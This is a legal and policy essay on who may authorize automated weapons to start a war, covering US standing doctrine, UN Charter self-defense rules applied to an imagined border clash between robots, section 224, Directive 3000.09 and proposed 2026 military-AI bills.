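Johnson did not get his declaration from the 1985 appeal, and no published opinion seems to give the judges' reasons. A revised complaint added the claim that launch on warning threatened his life and property without due process of law. A district judge dismissed it as raising a political question, and by 1988 another panel of the same appeals court was considering the case.

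The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. In *Clifford J. Johnson, Plaintiff-appellant, v. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger, Defendant-appellee*, Judge Beezer (1988) held that Johnson lacked standing. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must show a personal injury that is more than speculative, that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably remedy. Beezer considered the effects of nuclear strategy too uncertain, and Johnson shared the danger with everyone else. His knowledge of computers gave him an interest in the problem but no personal stake. Beezer suggested that such complaints belong with the elected branches, but did not decide whether the case was a political question or whether launch on warning was constitutional.

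Earlier that year the same court had allowed a group in Oregon to sue over radio towers for a military network built to keep working after nuclear explosions, because its members lived in or used the areas around the towers. The group still lost, because the court held that the Air Force did not have to study the environmental effects of nuclear war (ELR, *No GWEN Alliance of Lane County v. Aldridge*, 1988). A person who lives beside an automated weapon might therefore be able to challenge its construction, but would have a harder time challenging the war it could start.

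The rule that defeated Johnson has lasted. In 2015 a federal judge cited his case when dismissing a suit by the Marshall Islands, which sought to make the United States negotiate nuclear disarmament. The judge also found that the islands lacked standing, Courthouse News reported. Someone whose relatives died when an automated system fired by mistake would have a concrete injury, but only after the shooting had begun. An officer ordered to switch the system on might have a better claim before then, but when a soldier challenged the mining of Haiphong, the judges avoided that question too.

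### A tool or a delegate?

Since no court has settled the matter, the argument depends on how to describe the machine. On one view, it is a tool that carries out an order the president gave earlier, like the timers in the Haiphong mines, which nobody would call Nixon's delegates. On the other view, it is a delegate, because the president approved only a general policy and the machine judged a particular event that no person had reviewed.

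A system could have a fixed rule to fire if satellites and ground radar both report at least 50 warheads heading for the United States and nobody with authority answers a call for four minutes. A president can read this rule before approving it, and anyone on the staff can say what the system would do if there were 49 warheads, or if there were 60 and someone with authority answered the call. The system looks like a tool because people did all the weighing beforehand.

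A fixed rule can still produce a disaster the president never intended. If the system had relied on warning messages like those of June 1980, random numbers above 50 could have satisfied the count. A system that fired because of them would have carried out the president's order on false information, without exercising any judgment, so "delegation" is a poor name for that failure. Eisenhower had worried about the same thing with people, and tightened his instructions so that nobody would assume nuclear authority "through accident or misinformation."

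The software may also differ from the rule the president read. In the forum that circulated Johnson's complaint, the computer scientist John McCarthy denied that any accepted principle of computer science showed that the programs for a missile shield were impossible to write and debug. His fellow computer scientist David Parnas replied that he was making a weaker claim, that nobody could know with confidence that such a program met its specification or that the specification was right. That is a strong objection to a large battle-management program but a weaker one to a short rule with three conditions, which engineers can check much more thoroughly. The sensors that supply the rule's numbers are harder to check than the rule itself.

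A learned classifier is harder to call a tool. Engineers train it on recorded launches, exercises and simulated attacks until it can sort new events into attacks and false alarms, so nobody writes the test it applies. Suppose a large rocket breaks up in orbit and its fragments fall toward Alaska. The president's staff could find out what the classifier would do only by simulating the event, and they could not simulate an event that nobody had thought of. According to *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018), one attraction of machine learning is that it can find patterns in data that human analysts cannot see. In a system that can start a war, this is also the problem, because a president cannot review those patterns in advance.

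Supporters of the tool view can answer that people rely on many things they do not understand, including sniffer dogs, because those things have a good record. A president could order a launch whenever the classifier reports an attack with 99.9 percent confidence. That order is clear, but it means launching in response to whatever the classifier labels an attack. The classifier also cannot have much of a record, because there has never been a large nuclear missile attack to test it on. Engineers can count its false alarms on ordinary days, but every example of such an attack in its training data is invented. Retraining the classifier in a software update may also change the behavior the president approved.

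The delegate view also has difficulties, because a classifier, unlike a general, cannot ask what a power means, refuse to use it, or face a court-martial for abusing it. Calling the classifier a delegate may also draw attention away from the people who made the choices. If engineers decided which simulated events counted as attacks, and an officer set the confidence level for firing, they decided much of what would start a war. On this account, the president has subdelegated to people, including some far below the Seventh Army commander whom Eisenhower was unwilling to trust. The remedy would be for the president or the secretary of defense to approve the training examples and the confidence level personally, and to do so again after every significant update. They would still be approving a system whose response to an unforeseen event nobody could predict.

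### Deeks's position and the best reply to it

Deeks leans toward the delegate view but does not call such systems unconstitutional. In *Delegating war initiation to machines* she leaves that question to each country's law, and, according to UVA Law, she wants Congress to pass laws requiring strong oversight. Her cautious position does not depend on whether a machine counts as a delegate. If the president's choice to rely on software has the same drawbacks as delegating to a general, Congress has similar reasons to know about it.

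The best reply is that Eisenhower delegated far more discretion than a president would give a machine that fires only at missiles already in flight. He let a general decide whether an attack with tanks and artillery was serious enough to justify nuclear war. If a president may lawfully make that larger grant, the smaller one should be lawful too. A president who personally writes the machine's rule may also keep more control than one who relies on the temperament of whichever general is in command that day.

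The reply works well for a fixed rule with a narrow trigger, provided that Eisenhower's grant was lawful. Engineers could even build in some of his safeguards, such as software that keeps trying to contact the president and stops firing when someone answers. The reply is much less convincing for a classifier. Eisenhower could leave a lot to his commanders because he expected them to understand what he wanted, even in situations the instructions did not cover, and to hold back if something seemed wrong. Vasili Arkhipov held back in this way aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962. A classifier might also treat a case like that as doubtful, but only if something in its training had prepared it to.

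## International law on an attack that no official ordered

The United Nations Charter binds states whatever their own laws allow. If a machine sinks a foreign ship, that ship's government will judge the attack by the Charter, even if the Constitution lets a president leave the decision to the machine.

### The ban on force and the exception for self-defense

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The ban does not apply if the Security Council authorizes the force or the state where it is used consents. Otherwise a government has to justify force under Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs" and requires the defender to report its actions to the Security Council.

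Customary law also requires force to be necessary, meaning that peaceful measures would not have stopped the attack, and proportionate, meaning that it does not go beyond what stopping the attack requires. Both requirements appear in an 1842 letter by Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, about the Caroline, an American steamer that British-Canadian forces had sunk in US territory. Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Many governments and lawyers take this to permit force against an imminent attack, while others read Article 51 literally and reject any defense before an attack begins.

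In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a case about American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, the International Court of Justice limited the term "armed attack" to the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from a "mere frontier incident." Under this reading, a state can suffer illegal force without gaining the right to use force in response. The US government rejects this distinction and claims a right of self-defense against any illegal use of force.

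In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the court applied the proportionality test to the attacks Reagan ordered in April 1988 after a mine damaged the USS Samuel B. Roberts. American forces had destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. As Kleczkowska (2023) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence*, the court held that the response was disproportionate to the mining of a single ship, which had not sunk, by an unidentified party.

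### A rule written before the facts

Necessity and proportionality depend on what is happening when a weapon fires, which its programmers cannot know months earlier. This hardly matters when the target is a missile already in flight. Kleczkowska considers automatic interceptors lawful because an attack begins when the other side launches, before anything lands. Force is necessary because no protest would stop the missile, and destroying it is rarely disproportionate. If the object really is a missile, the programmers can answer nearly every legal question in advance.

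The legality of return fire is much less settled. Suppose a navy instructs its uncrewed boats to sink any ship that fires on them. Sinking a ship that keeps firing could be lawful, but sinking one whose captain has stopped firing and radioed an apology would probably be a reprisal, which the Charter forbids. Programmers can add a condition for the apology, but they can't list every such case. Kleczkowska concludes that a machine can reliably meet the two tests only in situations its designers anticipated. She would still allow autonomous weapons in self-defense if people program them properly and activate them in suitable circumstances.

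She would not let autonomous weapons strike first, because programmers would have to define an imminent threat, on which governments disagree, and decide what evidence proves one. They would also have to specify how much force would be proportionate to an attack that has not happened.

Webster's phrase about having no moment for deliberation describes the emergency a government faces, not the speed of its weapons. A government that has ten minutes to think does not meet his test by fielding a weapon that responds in half a second.

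### The robots on the Estonian border

The border scenario that Deeks took from a New York Times blog shows how these rules apply to an accident. Estonian and Russian patrols meet in the snow, each with a tracked robot that carries a machine gun and can recognize people and vehicles. An Estonian soldier trips and fires his rifle. The Russian robot classifies the gunshots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots fire on the soldiers, killing or injuring a dozen.

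Estonia is responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, but a stray burst of fire that hits nobody is far too minor to count as an armed attack. Russia therefore had no armed attack to defend itself against, and its robot's response was illegal unless the law excuses the mistake.

The reply was almost certainly a use of force by Russia. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which lawyers generally accept as customary law, a state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders. Soldiers brought the robot on patrol and switched it on, although the robot itself is not a member of those forces. The *Nicaragua* judgment supports this reading. The court held that the United States had used force by mining Nicaraguan ports, although each mine exploded without any new decision in Washington. Deeks and colleagues reason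 that a state must be responsible for an algorithm as it is for its human agents, since otherwise it could escape responsibility by automating.

A court may hold a state responsible for an attack without deciding who fired. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. The court said it was "not necessary" to decide who had launched the missile, because Russia was responsible for military attacks in the area, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Europe's top human rights court rules Russia at fault for shooting down* (2025). The court applied human rights law, not the UN Charter's rules on the use of force.

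Russia might blame the soldier who tripped. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual from legal causation. The stumble was a factual cause, because nobody would have died without it. Legal causation also requires the harm to be reasonably direct and foreseeable. A stray shot is foreseeable on a border where patrols carry loaded rifles, so most of the legal responsibility would fall on whoever approved setting the robot to return fire.

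Whether Russia's fire was an armed attack is less certain. Several soldiers were hit, but a clash between two patrols is close to what the court seems to have meant by a frontier incident. Estonia belongs to NATO, whose members treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, so the classification could matter to 31 other governments.

Estonia has a better claim to self-defence than Russia if its robot was reacting to the Russian robot's fire, though the scenario does not say what triggered it. Even then, the Estonian response also fails the necessity test. The attack came from the Russian robot, and disabling it would have ended the danger. The Estonian robot instead shot at soldiers who had not fired, which would not have stopped the attack.

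By the next morning, Estonia's case for using force depends on what Russia does. If Russia admits a malfunction and switches its robots off, Estonia has no attack left to stop. If Russia leaves them running along the border, Estonia could argue that another attack is likely.

### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

The International Court of Justice has hinted that intent matters. In *Nicaragua* it found some cross-border incursions hard to classify because it knew little about their circumstances or possible motives. In *Oil Platforms* it looked for evidence that Iran had laid mines with the specific intention of harming American ships, and did not find it.

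Green, in *Self-Defence*, argues against considering intent at all. Outsiders are much less able to examine a government's state of mind than to examine how grave an attack was, whether force was a last resort and whether the defender used too much of it. Software makes intent even harder to examine. Deeks and colleagues note that a state could hide its purpose in code that nobody else can interpret and then call a deliberate attack an accident.

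An intent requirement would also have the strange result that soldiers under fire from a malfunctioning robot had no right under Article 51 to destroy it, because its fire could never be an armed attack. But ignoring intent entirely could let a government go to war over a software fault. The necessity test would avoid both problems. Soldiers could fire on the robot while it was shooting, whatever the cause. Afterward, proof of an accident would be good evidence that no further attack was coming and that more force was therefore unnecessary.

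### When the defender is mistaken

Russia's best defense is that its robot's attack was an honest mistake. In January 2020, Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner after mistaking it for a missile. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) sets out three rules that could govern such a case. The right-hand column applies them to the border incident.

| Rule | Would Russia escape responsibility? |
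|---|---|
| An honest mistake excuses the state | Probably, if its officials sincerely trusted the robot |
| The mistake must be honest and reasonable | Only if they had built, tested and deployed it with reasonable care |
| No mistake excuses the state | No |

RMLNLU Law Review favors the strictest rule and cites the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when Russian warships fired on British fishing boats they mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. Russia paid compensation after an international inquiry.

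Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, tentatively prefers the middle rule, but only for on-the-spot reactions in an emergency of the kind Webster described. Some state practice supports this view. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible if it mistakenly believed it was under attack. By Milanovic's account, Britain, France, Japan and several other governments seemed to agree. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, but the two countries settled in 1996, before the court ruled.

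*Scenario 21*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, presents the opposing view. In the scenario, State A damages State B's power grid and plants evidence against State C, and State B disables State C's grid in retaliation. The paper concludes that State B is responsible to State C even though State A deceived it, because mistake is not a recognized excuse and a state that retaliates does so at its own risk. State A isn't responsible for the retaliation, because it did not help, direct or coerce State B. This would be harsh on states that automate their defenses, since Deeks and colleagues warn that an attacker could route an operation through another country to provoke an automatic reply against that country.

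The two views conflict less than they appear to. CCDCOE is discussing countermeasures, which are retaliation without force, and accepts that a particular rule of international law can make mistakes relevant. Milanovic argues that self-defense may be such a rule. In *Oil Platforms*, the court called the necessity requirement "strict and objective," which favors his critics, but it was not deciding a case of honest mistake. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) notes that the law of state responsibility does not appear to address such errors.

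Milanovic's exception fits machines poorly because it protects people who had only seconds to decide. The robot had no honest belief, and its programmers, who had months, had no belief about this particular gunshot. At most, they honestly believed that the robot would recognize attacks reliably. A government could fairly reply that the law should not excuse a frightened gunner while condemning a machine that makes the same mistake less often. This argument requires evidence of the machine's record, and it makes the care taken in design and testing the main issue.

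A government that fields many such machines can predict that some will go wrong. Even the imaginary rival navies, despite their low error rate, could expect about two false engagements every 90 days. Such a government would therefore find it difficult to plead force majeure, which excuses a breach caused by an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond a state's control. A state cannot use this excuse if it helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, argues that it should never shield states from violations caused by autonomous weapons. Kleczkowska would keep the excuse available for a fatal mistake or an unforeseen collapse of the system that supplies the weapon's data. The hardest case is probably a well-protected weapon that a rival has secretly reprogrammed, because its owner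 could plausibly say that it had lost control.

### Precautions before automating a response

Deeks and colleagues recommend that an automatic reply do only what is needed to halt the attack until a person can assess the situation. The system should also raise an alarm, for example when an exchange with another system starts to escalate. Political and military leaders would decide on any counteroffensive. The recommendation was written mainly for cyber defense, but following it would have changed the outcome on the border. The stray burst had already ended, so no force was needed to halt it, and the Russian robot should have alerted someone and held its fire.

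Deeks and colleagues also want states to establish whether software can do the job. A cyberattack leaves measurable traces, but a government massing troops may be bluffing, and there have been too few armed attacks since 1945 to train a program to tell the difference. They want developers to work with international lawyers, since "necessity" and "proportionality" have no agreed translation into code and a new administration may interpret them differently. States should then test the system, set acceptable rates for false alarms and missed attacks, and keep supervising it in use. A government must also be ready to explain itself afterward, and other states will not accept "We went to war because the computer told us to" as an explanation. Deeks and colleagues leave open how much of this the law already requires.

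One recent legal proposal would go further by requiring a state to demand very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it and test it against a simulated adversary's system. After an accident, the state would also have to prove that it had taken care. The rationale is that an unplanned clash between two automated craft might have been unforeseeable in 2015 but is foreseeable now. Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *“Mistakes” In War* that the law already holds states responsible for preventing certain errors during a war.

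Governments have given little sign of which standard they accept. Leys examined papers that the United States, Russia and China had submitted to UN talks on autonomous weapons and found that none considered the law on starting wars. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 didn't consider it either. Leys nevertheless thinks that, under the right rules, autonomous weapons could improve compliance with that law.

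### What a national vote cannot authorize

A legislature cannot make an attack lawful under international law by approving it in advance. Under the articles on state responsibility, a country's own law has no effect on whether it has broken an international obligation. If Congress allowed uncrewed boats to fire whenever 20 large ships entered a zone near Taiwan, the president would have permission under US law, but China would still have a strong legal claim if the boats sank ferries during a customs inspection. American courts generally apply a newer statute over an older treaty, so a US court might not hold the officer who armed the boats liable, even though the United States had breached the UN Charter.

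Domestic and international law differ most when a statute makes a machine's detection of an attack the condition for using force, because a false alarm would then satisfy the statute but not the UN Charter.

Congress could also have to pay for the mistake. A state that breaks its international obligations owes full reparation, and lawyers disagree about whether it still owes compensation when the law excuses its error.

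## Laws that require a human decision before force is used

A legislature can stop its own government from building a machine that might launch an unlawful attack, though it cannot make such an attack lawful under the UN Charter. Congress did this for one kind of weapon in section 224 of the defense act of December 4, 1987. The section forbids federal agencies to support control systems that would let a missile defense fire in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority."

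### The argument over Star Wars

President Reagan proposed a national missile shield in March 1983. Its planners hoped to destroy Soviet missiles as they climbed, either during the boost phase or during the few minutes after it, called the post-boost phase, when a missile's upper stage releases its warheads and decoys one at a time.

At a Senate hearing in April 1984, officials conceded that weapons in orbit might have to fire before the White House could decide, and that a computer might have to decide instead. When Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the process, George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, replied that he had not.

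Critics doubted that anyone could trust the software. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the program on battle-management computing. Critics also expected Soviet engineers to build faster-burning missiles, which would leave even less time for a person to decide. A mistaken shot could have killed cosmonauts even if, as supporters could argue, it killed nobody on the ground. Soviet space launches also passed through a boost phase, and several in 1987 carried crews.

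Congress did not address most of this dispute in Section 224. It let the research continue and required only that a person take part in the decision to fire.

### What section 224 forbids

| Words of the statute | Effect |
|---|---|
| "plan for, fund, or otherwise support" | The ban applies to planning and budgeting, years before a weapon exists |
| "command and control systems" | It covers the software and communications that direct the weapons, not the interceptors |
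| "boost or post-boost phase" | It leaves out Patriot, Phalanx and the interceptors in Alaska and California |
| "would permit" | It covers a system with an automatic mode, even if commanders promise not to use it |
| "damaging or lethal fire" | It covers a laser that cripples a missile as well as an interceptor that smashes it |
| "affirmative human decision" | A chance to veto the shot is not enough |
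| "appropriate level of authority" | The president need not be the one who decides |

Congress did not specify when the person has to decide. Section 224 is more naturally read as requiring a decision after sensors report a launch than as allowing one in advance. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that a commander who switches on automatic firing during a crisis has made an affirmative decision to shoot at any missile launched afterward. On that reading, the section would forbid almost nothing, because someone switches on every machine. One decision could probably cover a whole raid, since the statute does not call for separate approval of each missile.

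Section 224 also does not specify the decision-maker's rank. Daniel Karbler, the retired general, wanted authority over Golden Dome's interceptors delegated to the lowest possible level, and the statute would allow that as long as a person holds the authority.

### Does it still bind Golden Dome?

Section 224 is very probably still in force. Congress set no expiry date, and a 2026 copy of the U.S. Code still lists it in the notes to *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget* without marking it repealed. That suggests the FY2026 defense act, which became law in December 2025, left it in place. No section heading in *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the U.S. Senate's version of the FY2027 act, suggests a repeal either.

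The operative words of section 224 cover any strategic defense against ballistic missiles, although its heading refers to Reagan's program, which ended long ago. The best argument against applying the section is that Congress was thinking of that program. A second argument relies on a December 2017 law in which Congress told the Missile Defense Agency to develop orbital interceptors for boost-phase defense and to build a test bed for their fire control. Congress made no exception to section 224 in that law, and the agency can obey both by leaving a person in the firing decision.

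This obligation could be expensive, because allowing 30 seconds for a decision would more than double the number of orbiting interceptors needed against solid-fuel missiles. Section 224, on its natural reading, bars agencies from even planning the control software for the cheaper, automatic version of the system.

A requirement for a human decision is hard to enforce because the software will be secret and a citizen who sued would probably lack standing, as Clifford Johnson did. That leaves congressional committees to ask how the system fires. They would have a good opportunity under the Senate's FY2027 bill, which would hold back some money until an independent analysis of space-based missile defense is finished. But it would also end a requirement that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, review missile-defense purchases.

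### The Pentagon's own rule

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, covers many more weapons than section 224. Officials apply the directive in stages.

They first decide whether a weapon needs senior review. Four categories do not:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected
- supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects
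- supervised systems that defend uncrewed craft, again by firing only at objects
- systems that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

Phalanx and Patriot fit the second category even in automatic mode. Exempt weapons must still satisfy the directive's general rules on design and testing.

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the proposal before formal development begins. Before the military fields the weapon, a similar group reviews it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Both groups look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. It must also keep to the time and area its commander intended, and either stop or ask an operator for instructions if it cannot.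 A substantial change to its algorithms or mission, which may include retraining a target classifier, requires a new review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. A crisis over Taiwan would create such a need, and it is also when a mistaken shot would be most likely to start a war.

The directive is executive policy, so a secretary of defense can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress, though a statute requires notifying the defense committees of changes. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a rewrite through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment." The memorandum calls for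 AI systems that people can monitor and correct, but it does not use the phrase "human judgment," the core of the existing directive.

The 90 days ended in early September. That week *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, urged the Pentagon to build human control into autonomous weapons and worry less about defining them. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive since, so the 2023 one is the best available guide to its rules.

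### Nuclear weapons

In the FY2025 defense act, signed in December 2024, Congress declared a US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy comes with no spending ban or penalty. Its focus is on how others carry out a decision the president has already made.

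Executive policy used to go further. A framework issued with President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from using AI to remove people from the critical steps in a president's nuclear decision. President Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance," which seems to include that framework. The classified annex that Trump ordered may contain a replacement.

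The Senate Armed Services Committee's FY2027 text would turn the principle into a prohibition by forbidding the military to use AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Senator Ed Markey and three House members from both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

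Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would bar AI from selecting nuclear targets and from carrying out a launch. It would work best together with the committee's proposal, because the committee's ban on AI decisions could still allow software to pick the targets. Gillibrand's ban would not clearly cover a computer that decided to go to war and told human crews to launch, although her bill also declares that AI may not replace accountable human judgment about force.

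Neither proposal deals with a president who has three minutes to approve a launch and only a computer's warning to go on. A person would make the decision, as both proposals require, but the danger that Clifford Johnson described in 1984 would remain.

### What prompted the bills of 2026

Gillibrand's bill was one of five on military AI that Democrats introduced around June 2026. The bills followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Trump's memorandum then told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system the military relies on.

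The war with Iran added to the pressure. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that US forces used Claude in the January capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and on the first day of the Iran campaign. A missile strike on an Iranian school killed 175 people, most of them young girls. Some suspected Claude, but the technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the blame on Maven, the military's main targeting software, and the officials behind it. Maven had relied on old information from when the school was part of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

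These events all concerned the choice of targets in operations that a president had already ordered, which is probably why the bills deal mostly with how a weapon selects a target and very little with how a war begins.

### The Senate committee's text

The committee finished its draft on June 10 and sent it to the full Senate by a vote of 18 to 9. The section on autonomous weapons mostly follows a bill that Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on defense, had introduced two days earlier. It also borrows heavily from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the section into the draft.

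The text would write the directive's review process into law, along with its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment." It would also spell out what a weapon needs:

- a way for operators to supervise it, and enough data for them to do so
- a way to intervene or end an engagement
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. Even a well-funded office could not run the millions of realistic encounters needed to prove that a weapon almost never fires by mistake in peacetime. A separate provision would create a repository of failures and near misses.

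Kelly's provision would put the directive's standard into a statute, which would stop a secretary of defense from deleting it but would not make it any stricter. The directive already lets a commander exercise judgment by deciding to deploy a weapon that then acts alone. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer therefore overstate what the provision would do when they say it would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it.

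The supervision requirement could be stricter, depending on what it means when communications fail. The boats that Pettyjohn and Campbell want in the Taiwan Strait are useful because they keep attacking under jamming, when no operator can watch or stop them. A court or an inspector might accept a stop command that works when the link does. Or the text might require a working link whenever a boat fires, which would rule out the outer zone of the hellscape. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it probably did not intend the stricter reading.

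### The rival bills

The sponsors disagree on what an autonomous weapon is. Gillibrand adopts the Pentagon's definition, a weapon that can "select and engage" targets without further intervention. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) covers a weapon that can "identify, select, or engage" them. A missile that homes in on a ship its operator chose engages the target but does not select it, so it might count as autonomous under Schiff's definition because of the "or". Just Security argued in July that disagreement over the term was a serious gap in policy.

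Kelly's original bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would set requirements for human judgment when autonomous weapons use force. His bill, Gillibrand's, Schiff's and one by Senator Elissa Slotkin would all protect Americans from military surveillance more specifically than the committee's text would.

Gillibrand's bill would prohibit autonomous weapons unless they fit an exception, whereas the directive permits those that pass review. The bill's exceptions resemble the directive's, with one large omission. They cover the defense of bases and vehicles with people aboard, but not the general defense of uncrewed craft. A drone boat alone at sea could not automatically shoot down a missile aimed at it, even though probably no one would object. Another exception allows the interception of surface-to-air missiles, which would help some uncrewed aircraft.

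A weapon outside the exceptions would need approval from Congress. The secretary of defense would first send the armed services committees a request explaining why a weapon with a person in the loop could not do the job, where and when the proposed weapon would operate, and how its designers would prevent "flash wars." Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would last three years. The bill would speed up the process by limiting Senate debate to ten hours and releasing the resolution from a committee that had not acted within 20 days.

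Gillibrand's procedure has two flaws, both of which would be easy to fix. The limits on the weapon would be in a classified annex, so the public could not see what Congress had approved. The bill also requires the resolution to name the weapon, but the wording it prescribes identifies the request only by its date.

The bill would strongly affect Golden Dome and the defense of Taiwan. A boost-phase defense that fires by itself would not fit the exception for local defense, because it would protect a continent. The secretary could ask Congress for a resolution approving it, but section 224 would still block it unless Congress changed that too. Boats that attack any ship in a kill box would also need a resolution, unless the Pentagon persuaded Congress that a commander who draws the box has "selected" everything that later enters it. The bill treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator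 picks "specific target groups," but does not define that phrase.

### Where the FY2027 act stands

None of this appears to be law as of early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked the defense act on July 14 to protest the handling of the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Kelly had already voted against the act in committee because of its cost and Trump's defiance of Congress over Iran, even though it included his provision.

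By September the watchdog group POGO (2026) called the act "almost done." But on October 22 the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include limits on military AI, and a Pentagon memo of November 30 allowed that Congress might not create the new command for uncrewed forces. The House has its own version of the act. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, with the House friendlier to industry. Negotiators could therefore weaken or drop the Senate's language before a final vote.

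The previous year's act did not fill the gap. The Institute for Law & AI counts a steering committee on advanced AI and a common method for assessing the Pentagon's models among the act's most notable AI provisions, but neither provision specifies who may order a weapon to fire.

### Design, a single shot, or the start of a war

A law can regulate how engineers build a weapon, who approves a particular shot, or who decides whether the country starts fighting. Existing and proposed rules mostly address weapon design.

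| Rule | Design | A single shot | The start of hostilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 224 | Bars automatic boost-phase control systems | A person must decide to fire | Only as a side effect |
| Directive 3000.09 | Review and testing | Judgment may come earlier, at deployment | No |
| FY2025 nuclear policy | No | A person must carry out a nuclear order | No |
| Senate committee's FY2027 text | Supervision, fail-safes and testing | No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon; otherwise flexible | Only if the war would begin with a nuclear launch |
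| Gillibrand's bill | Prohibits most autonomous weapons without a vote | A person must select the target, with exceptions for defense | Congress votes on the weapon, not on the war |

Section 224 comes closest to governing the start of a war, because a boost-phase shot in peacetime could easily be the war's first. But any officer of suitable rank can make the decision it requires, which is only that a missile is attacking. The section doesn't require anyone to consider whether shooting at the missile is worth a confrontation with China.

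Gillibrand's bill would make Congress consider escalation before the military fields a weapon. But members voting to approve a drone boat for "defense of the Taiwan Strait" would be deciding only whether to field it. If the boat sank a cutter two years later in a dispute they had never discussed, the president could cite their resolution as permission.

The other rules apply equally in peace and in war. Suppose a destroyer's automatic defense fires on an aircraft that turns out to have a crew. The directive exempts such a defense from senior review if an operator supervises it, and the directive's general rules on design and testing apply whether or not the United States is at war with the aircraft's owner. "Ultimate human responsibility" helps identify whom to blame afterward, but a commander can be responsible for a weapon without having decided to start a war.

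The War Powers Resolution addresses the start of hostilities, but it was written for cases where a president sends forces into them. Neither it nor any other US statute requires a person to decide to start a conflict before a conventional weapon starts one. The rules of engagement would be a sensible place for such a requirement because they already separate peacetime self-defense from attacks on a declared enemy, and the Senate's bill has a section on oversight of those rules.

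### Does waiting for approval lose the fight?

Many officers would object that a requirement for human approval could get their crews killed. Massed attacks make this objection especially strong. If *N* objects arrive over *T* seconds and a person needs *t* seconds to approve each shot, a ship needs at least this many people doing nothing else:

operators needed = (*N* × *t*) / *T*

If 200 drones arrived over two minutes, for example, and each approval to fire took four seconds, the approvals would keep seven people busy. Four seconds is also too little time to notice that a target taken for a drone is actually an airliner. An uncrewed boat that needs permission to fire will not fire if jamming blocks that permission. The enemy may also not require human approval. The White House memorandum accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little regard for human oversight.

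The arithmetic is correct, but it is an argument only against approving each shot separately. An officer could approve fire on the whole raid with one command, which would take seconds regardless of the number of drones. The directive and Gillibrand's bill also exempt supervised defenses of crewed ships and bases, where a delay would kill people soonest. Section 224 has no such exemption, but it seems to require only one decision per attack.

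Jamming is a harder problem because it can cut the links a commander uses to give permission. A commander can sometimes give permission after an attack has clearly begun and before the links fail. If the links fail first, legislators have to choose between boats that hold their fire during an invasion and boats that keep fighting after a ceasefire, however good the software becomes.

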